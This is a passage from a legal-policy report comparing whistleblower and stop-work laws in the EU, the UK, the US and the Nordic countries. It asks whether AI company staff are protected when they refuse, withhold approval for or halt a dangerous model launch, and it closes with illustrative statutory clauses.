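In Paris, the analyst is well protected when telling the AI Office or a French authority that the launch breaks Article 55. This should hold in both variants if the analyst has reasonable grounds for the belief. A report that the launch breaks only SB 53 would not qualify under the Directive, because SB 53 is not EU law. In London, the analyst can rely on danger alone in either variant, and is safest raising it inside the company first.

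French law doesn't specifically protect an engineer in Paris who declines to start the deployment. The right of withdrawal doesn't apply, since the engineer is in no physical danger. But dismissal requires a "real and serious" cause, and the engineer can argue that declining to help break the AI Act isn't one. If the engineer reported the launch through the company's official channel before refusing, the presumption of retaliation would also apply. In London, the engineer can claim that refusing was an appropriate step under section 100, even in variant two, but only if the danger was imminent.

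The safety lead who withholds approval can make similar arguments. In Paris, a written objection sent through the internal channel counts as a report, and because the code emphasizes independent risk assessment, a company that signed it will find it harder to call the lead too strict. In London, withholding approval may also be an appropriate step.

The lead might also rely on section 100(1)(a), which protects employees whom the employer has designated to reduce health and safety risks. TLT's *Dismissal for health and safety 'friction' automatically unfair* reports that in *Sinclair v Trackwork*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied it to an employee dismissed over the friction his safety work had caused. That ruling would counter an employer's argument that it objected only to the lead's manner. But the provision concerns risks "at work", and an AI safety lead mostly deals with risks to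 people elsewhere.

The on-call engineer who stops the deployment has little protection in Paris. The Framework Directive might help if no manager was available, but the French right of withdrawal only covers leaving a dangerous situation and doesn't extend to shutting down its source. The engineer would mainly have to argue that stopping the deployment was not a good enough reason for dismissal, which would be difficult if the company's instructions had reserved that decision for someone else.

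The same engineer would have a better argument in London than under any American law now in force. Section 100 protects what employees do as well as what they say, so the company cannot defeat the claim merely by showing that it objected to the act. If the company admits that it dismissed the engineer for stopping the job, it has conceded the reason for the dismissal, and the dispute would then be about whether the engineer reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent and whether stopping the job was appropriate. Written authority to stop unsafe deployments would help show that it was appropriate. Without that authority, the engineer could still win, but would have to show why the danger could not wait for someone who had it.

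## Which laws in other industries protect refusing or stopping work?

The UK's health and safety rule may protect an engineer in London who stops a dangerous deployment, although Parliament did not write it for software. Laws elsewhere protect workers who refuse or halt work in nuclear plants, on railways, on oil platforms and in other risky workplaces. Few of these laws could apply to an AI company's launch, but several protect actions that no AI law yet covers.

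### Refusing to break the law

Section 5851 of title 42 of the United States Code protects nuclear industry workers from retaliation. Robert Mackowiak, the inspector who halted faulty work with red tags, brought his case under an earlier version. Congress added a refusal clause in 1992. The clause, reproduced in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), protects an employee who "refused to engage in any practice made unlawful" by the nuclear statutes, "if the employee has identified the alleged illegality to the employer". OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, handles retaliation complaints under this law and more than twenty others.

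A nuclear worker who refuses without identifying the alleged illegality to the employer therefore has no protection under this clause. California's section 1102.5(c) has no such condition. The nuclear clause doesn't mention a reasonable belief, so an employer could argue that the practice must actually be illegal. The worker could answer that the clause only requires identifying an "alleged" illegality. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule (in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) also covers refusals to engage in practices that violate requirements made under the statutes.

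The law covers companies that hold or seek nuclear licences, their contractors, and some contractors of the Department of Energy. An AI company that supplies a control system to a nuclear power plant could be a contractor, and its engineers could then refuse to help install a system that breaks nuclear safety rules. But the launch in the example at most breaks SB 53, which is not a nuclear law.

A broader refusal clause applies to companies that make or sell consumer products. Section 2087 of title 15, as it appears in OSHA's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*, protects employees who "objected to, or refused to participate in" a task or practice that they reasonably believed broke consumer product safety law. It covers employees who are reasonably mistaken and those whose ordinary duties include raising objections. New York's and New Jersey's refusal clauses use nearly the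 same verbs.

This clause could cover some AI work. According to OSHA, consumer products include goods for use in a home, a school or recreation, but not products such as motor vehicles that other agencies regulate. A talking toy that runs on a language model would qualify, so an engineer at the toy's manufacturer could refuse to ship it if they reasonably believed that it broke a safety standard. A model that people use through a website is a harder case, because the act defines a consumer product as an "article". An engineer who refused to launch such a model would also need to identify a product safety rule that the launch broke, and no well-known product safety rule limits a general-purpose model's capabilities.

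Both laws exclude an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer. Someone who halts work in protest could therefore lose protection. For example, if a nuclear plant must keep a monitoring system running and an operator switches it off to stop some other illegal practice, the operator has deliberately caused a violation and loses the protection.

The refusal clause for railway workers has two advantages for someone like the engineer who declines to start the deployment. The text in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* protects employees who lawfully and in good faith "refuse to violate or assist in the violation of" a federal rule on railway safety or security. Including "assist in" counters the argument that only the company, not the employee, would have broken the law. Unlike section 1102.5(c), the clause also applies if an employer punishes someone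 because it thinks they are about to refuse. An AI company that supplies a railway with software for directing trains could be covered as a contractor, but only for refusals to break railway rules.

### Refusing to face danger at work

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980) concerned two factory workers who refused a task because it might have killed them. At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught objects that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers sometimes had to step on the screen, and several had fallen partly through. Whirlpool was replacing the mesh with heavier wire, but on 28 June 1974 a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section that it had not yet replaced.

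Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, two other maintenance workers, complained to the plant's maintenance superintendent and pointed out dangerous areas to their foreman. Dissatisfied with the response, they asked the plant's safety director on 9 July how to contact OSHA. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing but gave them the contact details, and Deemer called the agency that day. The next night their foreman ordered them to work on a section of the old screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

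The Occupational Safety and Health Act, the main federal law on workplace safety, does not mention a right to refuse dangerous work. The Secretary of Labor had created one by regulation, and Whirlpool argued that he lacked the power to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation unanimously, according to *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), because Congress had intended to prevent injuries and make employers remove dangers.

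Whirlpool pointed out that Congress had rejected two related proposals. One would have made employers pay staff who stayed away from work for safety reasons, and the other would have let the Labor Department temporarily close a plant in an emergency. The Court replied that the regulation did neither. It let Deemer and Cornwell keep off the screen, but it did not require employers to pay for the time refused, or let employees order the company to fix the screen or close the section to everyone else.

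The right itself is a narrow exception. Under the regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, an employer may ordinarily discipline an employee who refuses normal work "because of alleged safety or health hazards", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to OSHA's investigators, lists what an employee must show to come within the exception:

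- The employee reasonably feared death or serious injury.
- The employee refused in good faith.
- There was no reasonable alternative, such as another task or a safer way to do the same one.
- There was too little time to have the authorities remove the danger.
- Where possible, the employee had asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer had not done so.

OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 financial year, and another 138 the following year, because it judged the refusals unprotected. Garrahan thought some investigators were applying the conditions too strictly. In one case, a labourer refused to drive a forklift he said he had never been trained to use, and the employer dismissed him about ten minutes later. OSHA rejected his complaint because he had not called the agency, but it didn't find out whether he had had time to call. Garrahan also reminded investigators that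 when an employee complains before refusing, the law may protect the complaint even if the refusal doesn't qualify.

An employee has to decide on the spot whether these conditions are met, and a court may disagree years later. *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a guide from the Communications Workers of America union, warns that the Supreme Court left that risk with the employee. A court that finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith will uphold the punishment.

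Section 6311 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to lay off or discharge someone for refusing work that would break a workplace safety law or standard, if the violation would create a "real and apparent hazard" to that person or a colleague, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 6311*. The text doesn't mention the employee's belief about the law, so an employee in California needs an actual violation as well as a visible danger, whereas the federal regulation requires only a reasonable fear. An employee fired or laid off in violation of the section can sue for wages for the time they were out of work, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

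AB 1371, a bill introduced in 2025, would have replaced this test with a "reasonable apprehension" of danger and guaranteed full pay during a justified refusal. In a fact sheet on the bill, the California State Assembly (2025) called meeting the present conditions "incredibly difficult and rarely achieved". The bill never left its first committee and died on 31 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1371* (2025).

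### Why these rules rarely fit a dangerous model

Rules like these can protect AI staff from ordinary workplace dangers. A technician could refuse to repair live electrical equipment in a data centre, or to stand beside a robot whose controlling model has not been responding to stop commands. The engineer in the example who declines to start the deployment faces no such danger, and that causes several problems.

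The federal regulation protects an employee who refuses "to expose himself to the dangerous condition", and the condition must be at the workplace. Section 6311 also covers danger to fellow employees, but not to the public. If the new model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims will probably be members of the public far from the workplace, and the engineer who started the deployment may be no more exposed than anyone else.

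Timing is also a problem because the federal regulation requires that there be too little time to involve the authorities. If management announced a launch two weeks ago, an employee has had plenty of time to call an agency, even if no agency has the power to stop the launch. Garrahan's memo includes a note that the risk "need not be 'imminent'", which would help with harm that might come weeks after a launch, but an employee must still meet the other conditions.

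Refusing work protects the person who refuses better than it protects others. When Deemer and Cornwell stayed off the screen, they were safe. If an engineer refuses to deploy a model, a colleague can deploy it an hour later, and the public is in just as much danger. Protecting refusal can therefore be enough for a law that aims to keep workers from injury, but protecting the public from a model may require someone to halt the launch.

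Federal law does protect some workers who refuse in order to keep the public safe. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* summarises the rules for two such groups:

- Truck drivers and others who operate commercial vehicles may refuse to drive if they reasonably fear serious injury to themselves "or to the public" because of the vehicle's condition.
- Seamen may refuse an order if they reasonably fear that carrying it out would seriously injure themselves, other seamen or the public.

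Members of either group must first have asked the employer to correct the problem, without success. But OSHA's summary lists no requirement to show that the danger was imminent or that there was no time to call an inspector. Neither group has to show that the employer was breaking the law. A driver with faulty brakes is in a similar position to an engineer with a faulty safeguard, since each would be operating something that could hurt strangers. However, the driver's law covers only commercial motor vehicles, so it could protect someone at a self-driving truck company who is responsible for operating the truck, but not someone launching a chatbot.

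### Withholding approval on the railways

The Federal Railroad Safety Act also protects an act very similar to the safety lead's in the example. Under section 20109(b)(1)(C) of title 49, a railway may not punish an employee for "refusing to authorize the use of any safety-related equipment, track, or structures" in a hazardous condition. Laws on refusal usually cover the employee's own work, but this provision protects a form of halting because it covers a decision that keeps other people from using the equipment.

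An employee has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The employee is responsible for inspecting or repairing the equipment, track or structures.
2. The employee believes that they are in a hazardous safety or security condition.
3. The refusal is in good faith, and the employee has no reasonable alternative to it.
4. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would conclude that the condition presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
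5. A reasonable person would also conclude that the situation is too urgent to remove the danger without the refusal.
6. Where possible, the employee has told the railway about the hazard and about the intention to withhold authorisation until the railway corrects it immediately, or properly repairs or replaces the equipment.

The danger can be to other people only, and no one has to be breaking a law. For example, a track inspector who is safe may still refuse to open a damaged bridge because a passenger train might fall from it.

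If the same clause covered AI models, the safety lead could use it in both variants, including variant two, where the company has lawfully removed the test from its framework. A lead who reviews test results and decides whether safeguards are ready has a job much like an inspector's. The lead could satisfy the duty to notify by writing a note that describes both the hazard and their intention not to approve the launch until the safeguards pass. An email describing only the failed test would be incomplete because it would leave out that intention.

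The company would dispute the other conditions. It might say that a smaller trial release was a reasonable alternative, or that the lead could have asked an executive to take over the decision. If the launch was a month away, it would say there was still time to fix the safeguards. Above all, it would deny that the danger was imminent. Imminence is also the main obstacle under the UK's section 100.

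The clause protects a refusal to authorise use but not an order to stop a train that is already running, so it would not protect someone in the on-call engineer's position who ends a deployment in progress. The railway's own security personnel, who protect passengers and goods, have the right only to report hazards, not to refuse work or withhold authorisation.

The present law doesn't cover a launch by an AI company. The section's rule on refusing to break the law expressly covers contractors, but its rule on hazardous conditions applies only to railway carriers and their officers and employees, which excludes even an AI company that works for a railway. A railway's own inspector could still rely on the hazardous-conditions rule when refusing to approve safety-related equipment that runs on an AI model.

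An employee who meets the conditions has a good chance of a remedy. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and may go to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision after 210 days. The rules on proof follow the same two steps as California's. An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay, compensation, and up to $250,000 in punitive damages. No contract can waive these rights.

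### Safety representatives who can stop work

Norway and Sweden give safety representatives the legal power to stop their colleagues' work. Both countries require most workplaces to have these representatives, who speak for the staff on health and safety. Employees elect them in Norway, while the local trade union usually appoints them in Sweden.

Under section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act, a representative may halt work if they consider that it puts employees' life or health in immediate danger and there is no other way to avert the danger at once. The representative may stop only as much work as necessary and must tell the employer about the halt and the reasons for it without delay. The halt lasts until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether work may continue.

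Sweden has a similar rule in chapter 6, section 7 of its Work Environment Act. The representative can halt work only if it involves immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health and the representative could not get the employer to fix the problem immediately. The halt then lasts until the Work Environment Authority rules on it.

Neither country makes the representative pay for losses that the halt causes. Without that protection, a representative could owe far more than an employee earns, because stopping a factory or a building site is expensive. An on-call engineer who stops a deployment faces a similar risk. If the company loses customers during the stoppage, it may threaten to sue the engineer as well as dismiss them. American whistleblower laws mostly cover dismissal and other punishment at work, not an employer's claim for its losses.

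Employers in the Nordic system also don't get to decide when work restarts. A Norwegian manager who disagrees with a representative has to persuade an inspector, whereas the executive in the example can overrule the safety lead within minutes.

An AI company in Oslo or Stockholm could have such a representative, but the representative could not stop most launches. Both laws concern danger to employees, so they share the main weakness of the American rules on dangerous work. A representative could halt a trial in which a model controls laboratory robots that might injure staff. A representative who halted a launch because the model might help outsiders make a weapon would exceed the statute and might lose the protection from liability it provides. The inspector would also have to judge whether a model was dangerous, which requires different expertise from judging a scaffold or a machine guard.

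### Stopping work on an oil platform

US offshore oil and gas companies must give a similar power to everyone on site. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, issued the rule in April 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill.

Under 30 CFR 250.1930, a company's procedures must give all workers, including contractors, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when there is an imminent risk or danger, and must let them decline a task for the same reason. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must obey it immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. Companies must explain these procedures to new staff and review them at safety meetings.

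The offshore rule gives staff much more than a company's general permission to "speak up" does. Under the rule, someone in the on-call engineer's position would have authority to stop the job whenever the danger was great enough, and the company could not reserve that decision for managers.

The definition of danger would also suit AI better than the rules on workplace injury do. It covers any workplace activity or condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The victims don't have to be in the workplace, so the definition can cover starting a deployment there that hurts people elsewhere. It also sets no limit on how soon the harm must follow, although a regulator might read one into the defined term, "imminent risk or danger".

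Some oil companies objected that the rule was too broad because most offshore work involves some danger. They asked the regulator to let people stop work only when a risk was "significant" as well as imminent. The regulator declined in the Federal Register (2013) because it thought a significant risk would be difficult to quantify. It left companies some freedom to decide which activities and risks their procedures should address.

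Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger does not exist or has passed. The company appoints this person, so the decision stays inside the company, unlike in Norway and Sweden, and a halt may last only a few minutes. The company must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. One commenter wanted the immediate supervisor to decide instead, but the regulator thought the person responsible for safety across the whole facility was better qualified.

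The weakest part of the rule is its protection against retaliation. Commenters had warned that in earlier accidents, voluntary stop-work programmes failed because staff hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. The regulator responded by making the programmes mandatory. If a company's programme falls short, the regulator can issue a notice of noncompliance, impose civil penalties or start proceedings to disqualify the company from operating offshore. But the rule gives a dismissed worker no procedure for getting the job back or claiming lost pay. A worker fired after stopping a job would need to sue under some other law, so the promise of "no reprisal" depends largely on enforcement by the regulator.

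The rule applies only to offshore oil and gas operations. A crew member could use it to stop drilling that an AI system was controlling dangerously, but the company that trained the system could still launch it elsewhere.

### Efforts to stop fraud

The False Claims Act, the federal anti-fraud law, has the broadest wording of any American law discussed here. It protects "other efforts to stop 1 or more violations", as quoted in Zuckerman Law's *False Claims Act Whistleblower Protection*. Congress added those words in 2009.

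Courts have read "other efforts" in the False Claims Act to include refusing. In *Chorches*, a 2017 case, an ambulance worker had refused to falsify a patient record that his employer could use to bill the government. According to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Anti-Retaliation Under the False Claims Act*, the federal appeals court for New York held that refusing to join the scheme was protected activity. The court considered whether the refusal was meant to prevent a false claim and could reasonably be expected to do so.

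An employee no longer needs to be close to bringing a fraud case to be protected. Before the amendments, some courts protected only conduct that pointed to a "distinct possibility" of a lawsuit. In *Ascolese*, the Third Circuit dropped that requirement in 2022 for efforts to stop a violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Third Circuit Confirms 2010 Statutory Expansion of Anti-Retaliation Whistleblower Protections* (2022). A reasonable mistake doesn't necessarily end a retaliation claim. Zuckerman Law quotes a 2018 ruling that protects employees with an "objectively reasonable belief" that the employer is breaking the act or soon will. Kini's retaliation claim against Tata Consultancy Services survived even though the claim that the company obtained work visas by fraud failed, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

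These rulings would cover an on-call engineer who stops a deployment only if the engineer is trying to stop fraud. A man named Lisenby sued the medical device company Olympus for retaliation after raising concerns about breaches of drug and device regulations. According to the Third Circuit, the appeals court that had also decided *Ascolese*, the trial court found no protected activity because he had not connected those concerns to false claims for payment. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the appeals court confirmed the need for such a connection. An engineer who stops a launch because it is dangerous, or because it breaks SB 53, would have the same difficulty.

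A government contract could provide the connection if an AI company plans to deliver a model to an agency and bill it for safeguard tests that nobody ran. An engineer who refuses to certify the tests would be in much the same position as the ambulance worker. An engineer who pauses the delivery to prevent the false bill could argue that this was also an effort to stop the fraud. That argument follows from the law's wording, but the rulings above concern people who reported or refused, not someone who shut down an employer's system.

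The act must also be lawful, which could exclude an engineer who had no authority to pause deliveries. The employee may also have more to prove than under California's whistleblower law or the railway law, which require showing only that the protected act was a contributing factor in the punishment. In *Mooney v. Fife* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that once an employer gives a legitimate reason for the punishment, the employee must prove that the reason was a pretext. In cases under the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, the employee must show that the punishment would not have happened without the protected act.

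### The conditions compared

If a law protects only refusal, colleagues may carry on with the work the employee refused, so the last column shows who controls that work.

| Law and protected act | Trigger | Belief standard | Must the employee raise the matter first? | Who decides when work resumes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear industry: refusing | A practice that nuclear law forbids | None stated, though the illegality need only be "alleged" | Yes | The employer |
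| Consumer products: objecting or refusing | A breach of product safety law | Reasonable belief | No | The employer |
| Federal workplace safety rule: refusing | Death or serious injury to the employee from a workplace hazard | Reasonable fear and good faith | Yes, where possible | The employer |
| California section 6311: refusing | A breach of a workplace safety rule that creates a hazard to staff | None stated; the hazard must be "real and apparent" | No | The employer |
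| Truck drivers and seamen: refusing because of danger | Serious injury to the worker or the public | Reasonable fear | Yes | The employer |
| Railways: withholding authorisation | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Reasonable belief and good faith | Yes, where possible | Not stated; the employee may hold out until the railway fixes the hazard |
| Norway: halting by a safety representative | Immediate danger to employees' life or health | The representative's own judgement | No, but must report the halt without delay | The labour inspectorate |
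| Sweden: halting by a safety representative | Immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health | None stated | Yes | The labour inspectorate |
| Offshore oil and gas: refusing or halting | Death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | The harm "could reasonably be expected" | No | The person with ultimate work authority on the facility |
| False Claims Act: lawful efforts to stop a violation | Fraud against the government | Reasonable belief | Not expressly, but the employer must know of the effort | Not stated |

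## How could a law protect refusing and halting AI work?

Legislators have protected people who refuse or stop dangerous work on railways and oil platforms, and they could do the same for people who work on AI. Few people have publicly debated whether they should. Published advice on AI whistleblower laws is mostly about disclosure. Some of it supports a right to refuse unlawful orders, but it hardly discusses halting work.

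### What the published advice covers

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* deals only with disclosure. It calls whistleblower laws "an information-gathering authority", and its account of California's section 1102.5 leaves out the refusal clause. In an August 2026 article, Sayidali and colleagues ask Congress to close three gaps, which concern confidentiality agreements, unpaid outside testers and employees' shares, but they don't mention refusing or halting work either.

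Yet all three had helped draft a refusal clause five weeks earlier. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes amending S. 1792, the Senate's AI whistleblower bill, to protect a person for "refusing to obey any directive" that they reasonably believe would require them to violate federal law or a state law on AI.

Other guides also support protecting refusal. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it best practice to protect someone who refuses an order to break the law. The US House's Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds lists the same protection in its *Best Practice Whistleblower legislation Standards*. *A Best Practice Guide for Whistleblowing Legislation* (2018), from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, recommends a right to decline "corrupt, illegal or fraudulent acts".

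None of these recommendations covers lawful but dangerous work, or stopping other people's work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closer to covering the latter, recommending emergency pauses that technical staff, as well as leaders, can trigger. But it describes how one hypothetical project should run, not what existing employers may do to their staff.

### The case for protection

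Reports may be too slow to stop a model launch, which a company can carry out in an hour. Ganz and Koch want agencies to answer whistleblowers by fixed deadlines. They cite the EU's deadlines, which are reasonable for an investigation but allow seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback.

A launch may also be impossible to undo, as when a company publishes a model's weights. The argument is weaker when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model, but it still cannot take back instructions that a user has already saved.

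The staff who approve a launch often understand the model best. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, write that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. They use this to argue for protecting disclosure, but it also supports protecting staff who refuse to approve a launch. A safety approval is a poor check if the company can dismiss anyone who withholds it. Still, someone who understands a danger may not know what losses a delay would cause, or who would bear them.

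Employees who can't refuse work may leave, and each resignation removes someone who might have objected to the next project. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over its military contracts.

### The case against

Employers need to direct work, and in a large company somebody will object to almost every launch. The judges who ruled against Grace Pierce, the doctor in the saccharin case, feared chaos if one person could decide a project's future based on conscience.

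That worry is serious for halting because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of people who can halt the work. Suppose 200 employees can each stop a launch, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that a safe launch is dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only two people can stop it, the chance is about 2%. Colleagues talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent, but giving everyone the power to halt will still produce more false alarms than giving it to a few. The problem is much smaller for refusal, because one engineer's refusal leaves the other 199 free to do the work.

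A mistaken halt also does more harm than a mistaken report. Bullock and Arnold call whistleblower protections "minimally burdensome", partly because they don't prevent companies from going to market. Protection for halting could keep a product off the market, at least for a while. Some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation have supported disclosure bills, but they may not support protection for halting.

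A halt at one company may also just help its competitors. In a 2026 letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask for individual employees to have a right to stop work.

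Refusal can also be a bargaining tool. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London who wanted a union asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Their campaign included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). One researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". Steinhorn reports that the company now argues a union may bargain only over holiday pay and hours.

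These employees state their aims openly, and bargaining is an ordinary way to pursue them. But an employer might fear that staff would use a safety law to pursue the same aims, by describing any project they dislike as dangerous. A law can reduce that risk by requiring employees to identify a specific breach or danger. A general objection to military work would not meet that requirement.

Finally, a regulator might make better decisions than an employee about when to halt AI work, because it can compare several companies' models and the companies' managers can't fire its staff. Several federal proposals would give a regulator the power to block dangerous models, but it would need enough staff to use that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the strength of a government check before release is limited by the capacity of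 the agency that runs it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The objections to a right to halt work are much stronger than those to a right to refuse it. A right to refuse burdens the employer little if somebody else can do the task. A right to halt is easier to defend if few people hold it, each halt is short, and somebody outside the dispute can review it.

### Breach or danger?

A law that protects refusal only when the work is illegal gives employers more certainty. The clause by Gitau and colleagues takes this approach, so it would not protect the engineer in variant two, where the company has lawfully removed the safety test.

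It might not help in variant one either because it covers only orders that require the employee personally to break the law, as the contractors bill does. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law that Transparency International holds up as a model, avoids this problem. It protects employees who "refused to participate in" an activity or assigned task that they reasonably believed broke a consumer finance rule, even if someone else was responsible for the breach.

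A law could also protect employees who refuse to break the company's own rules. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin wants S. 1792 to cover reports that a company has failed to follow its internal safety protocols. A similar clause for refusals would protect an engineer who won't skip a step in a launch checklist, even if the checklist isn't part of the framework. But management could still get around the clause by deleting the step beforehand.

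A law would protect the engineer in variant two only if danger triggers its protection. "Substantial and specific danger" is a sensible phrase to use because courts already know it from federal employment law. S. 1792 also requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, but legislators should leave that requirement out. Gitau and colleagues warn that it lets an employer point to any response, however cosmetic. For example, a company that replaced a failed safety test with an easier one could argue that it had responded.

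### Must the employee be right?

The guides disagree about whether an employee who refuses an order must be right that it involves a violation, though they don't discuss the disagreement. The House office's standard covers an order that "would require" a violation, which suggests that the employee must be right. Gitau and colleagues require only a reasonable belief.

Reasonable belief is the better standard for refusing because the company holds most of the evidence about the model and its own framework, and it loses little if a colleague takes over the task. The standard would also protect an engineer who reasonably relied on an outdated framework.

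Ganz and Koch would ask what a reasonable person "with a similar level of expertise" would have believed, which isn't an easy standard for experts to meet. A safety researcher, for example, would have to check evidence that a less specialised engineer might not know about.

They would also protect disclosures regardless of the employee's motive, because employers often use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. A refusal clause could also disregard motive while still requiring a sincere belief that the work is dangerous. It should protect an engineer who dislikes the manager but sincerely thinks the launch is dangerous, but not one who thinks the launch is safe.

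### Must the employee raise the concern first?

Requiring an employee to raise a concern before refusing or halting work gives the company a chance to fix the problem or explain why the employee is mistaken. It also creates a record that makes later excuses from either side less convincing.

The law should require only light internal reporting from employees who refuse or halt work. If employees had to complete an internal complaint before refusing, the launch would usually be over before they finished. The company might also have too much control over the complaint process. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI's whistleblower channels as running through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a claim. A short message to the manager who gave the order should be enough for a refusal. The law could reasonably require written reasons for withholding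 an approval, since that holds up everybody.

### Who may halt, and for how long?

A law could give every employee the power to halt work, or give it to elected safety representatives, as in Norway, or only to people whose approval the company already requires. The last option would produce the fewest false alarms and is the closest to the railway rule for inspectors. It would also let the company choose people whose judgement it trusts.

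But a company could then avoid the law by removing the approval step from its launch procedure. Legislators would have to require large developers to name at least one person who must approve each launch, and each training run above a stated risk level. They would also have to bar the company from replacing that person for withholding approval.

The law must also specify whether it protects only the employee or the halt as well. If it protects only the employee, an executive may overrule the safety lead at once but may not punish them. That answers most of the objections about cost but gives the public little protection. If the halt lasts until a regulator rules on it, as it does in the Nordic countries, a slow regulator could delay a harmless launch for months.

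One compromise is to let an employee halt work for a short time, with a deadline. The regulator could end the halt early or, if it has the power to issue emergency orders, extend it. If the regulator does nothing by the deadline, an executive could overrule the employee in writing. The regulator would need staff who can interpret the test results, and Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI disclosures have such expertise.

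### Who pays for a mistake?

Even a weak lawsuit over lost sales might frighten people into giving approval. Transparency International would rather the law prevent lawsuits over disclosures than give employees a defence to raise in court. Ghana's law makes whistleblowers liable only if they knew that the information was false and acted with malicious intent. A law on halting work could keep the requirement that the employee knew the information was false and drop malice, which is hard to prove.

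The company would then bear the consequences of an honest mistake. That is fair if the company chose the person and defined the approval, but less fair if anyone on the staff could halt the work.

The ban on retaliation also has to cover shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. A company could keep a safety lead in the same job, on the same salary, and still punish them severely by withholding shares.

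Ganz and Koch would also presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity. This would help a safety lead whom the company dismisses two months after such activity for being "inflexible". It adds little when the company admits that it dismissed an engineer for refusing.

### Two illustrative clauses

Both clauses below are illustrations, not text from any bill. The 72 hours in the approval clause is an arbitrary figure.

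Illustration of a refusal clause:

> An employer may not punish a worker for refusing to take part in an activity that the worker reasonably believes would violate a law or pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Where possible, the worker must first tell a manager why. The employer may give the task to someone else.

Illustration of a clause on withheld approval:

> If work requires a worker's approval, the employer may not punish the worker for withholding it on either of those grounds, provided the worker gives written reasons. The work must then wait 72 hours, unless the regulator allows it sooner. After that, a senior executive may approve it in writing and must send the worker's reasons and the executive's own to the regulator. The worker is not liable for losses from the delay unless the worker knew that the reasons were false.

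In variant one, the framework still contains the promise to run the test. The refusal clause protects the engineer who refuses to start the deployment, because the engineer can reasonably believe that the deployment would violate SB 53. The engineer doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

The safety lead can hold up the same launch for 72 hours. An executive may then approve the launch, but that approval doesn't make it legal. The regulator would have the executive's written reasons, which could help the state seek a penalty.

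In variant two the launch is legal, so both employees must base their case on its danger. They have a strong case if the failed test shows that users can easily get instructions for making a pathogen, but no case if it shows only that the model sometimes insults people. The executive can approve the launch after 72 hours unless the regulator has the power to stop it and does so. The launch then goes ahead, but the lead keeps the job.

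Suppose the engineer is mistaken. The safeguards failed on Monday, the company repaired them, and they passed on Wednesday morning. The engineer hasn't seen the new result and refuses on Wednesday afternoon. The refusal clause still protects the engineer if a reasonable engineer would also have missed the result. Protection ends if the manager shows the engineer convincing results and the engineer still refuses without a good reason. A safety lead who halted work because of the same reasonable mistake would not have to compensate the company for the delay.

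A refusal in bad faith can look just like one in good faith. Suppose an engineer who wants a pay rise tells the manager that the launch is dangerous, but writes to a friend that the safeguards are fine and now is a good time to pressure the company. The refusal clause doesn't protect the engineer, who doesn't believe the stated reason. Without the message to the friend, the company might struggle to prove bad faith. It could still ask why the danger was specific and substantial, and an engineer with no evidence would have trouble answering.

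### Why ending a run without authority would probably stay unprotected

Neither clause covers an on-call engineer who stops a deployment or training run without authority. Even legislators who wanted to protect AI staff generously would probably leave this out.

Many people at an AI company may have technical access to end a run, so the false-alarm problem would be at its worst. A sudden stop can also do harm, for example if hospitals rely on the system or if the stop destroys records that investigators need. Companies also have to protect their systems against sabotage, and a law that protected anyone who claimed to have seen a danger would give saboteurs an excuse.

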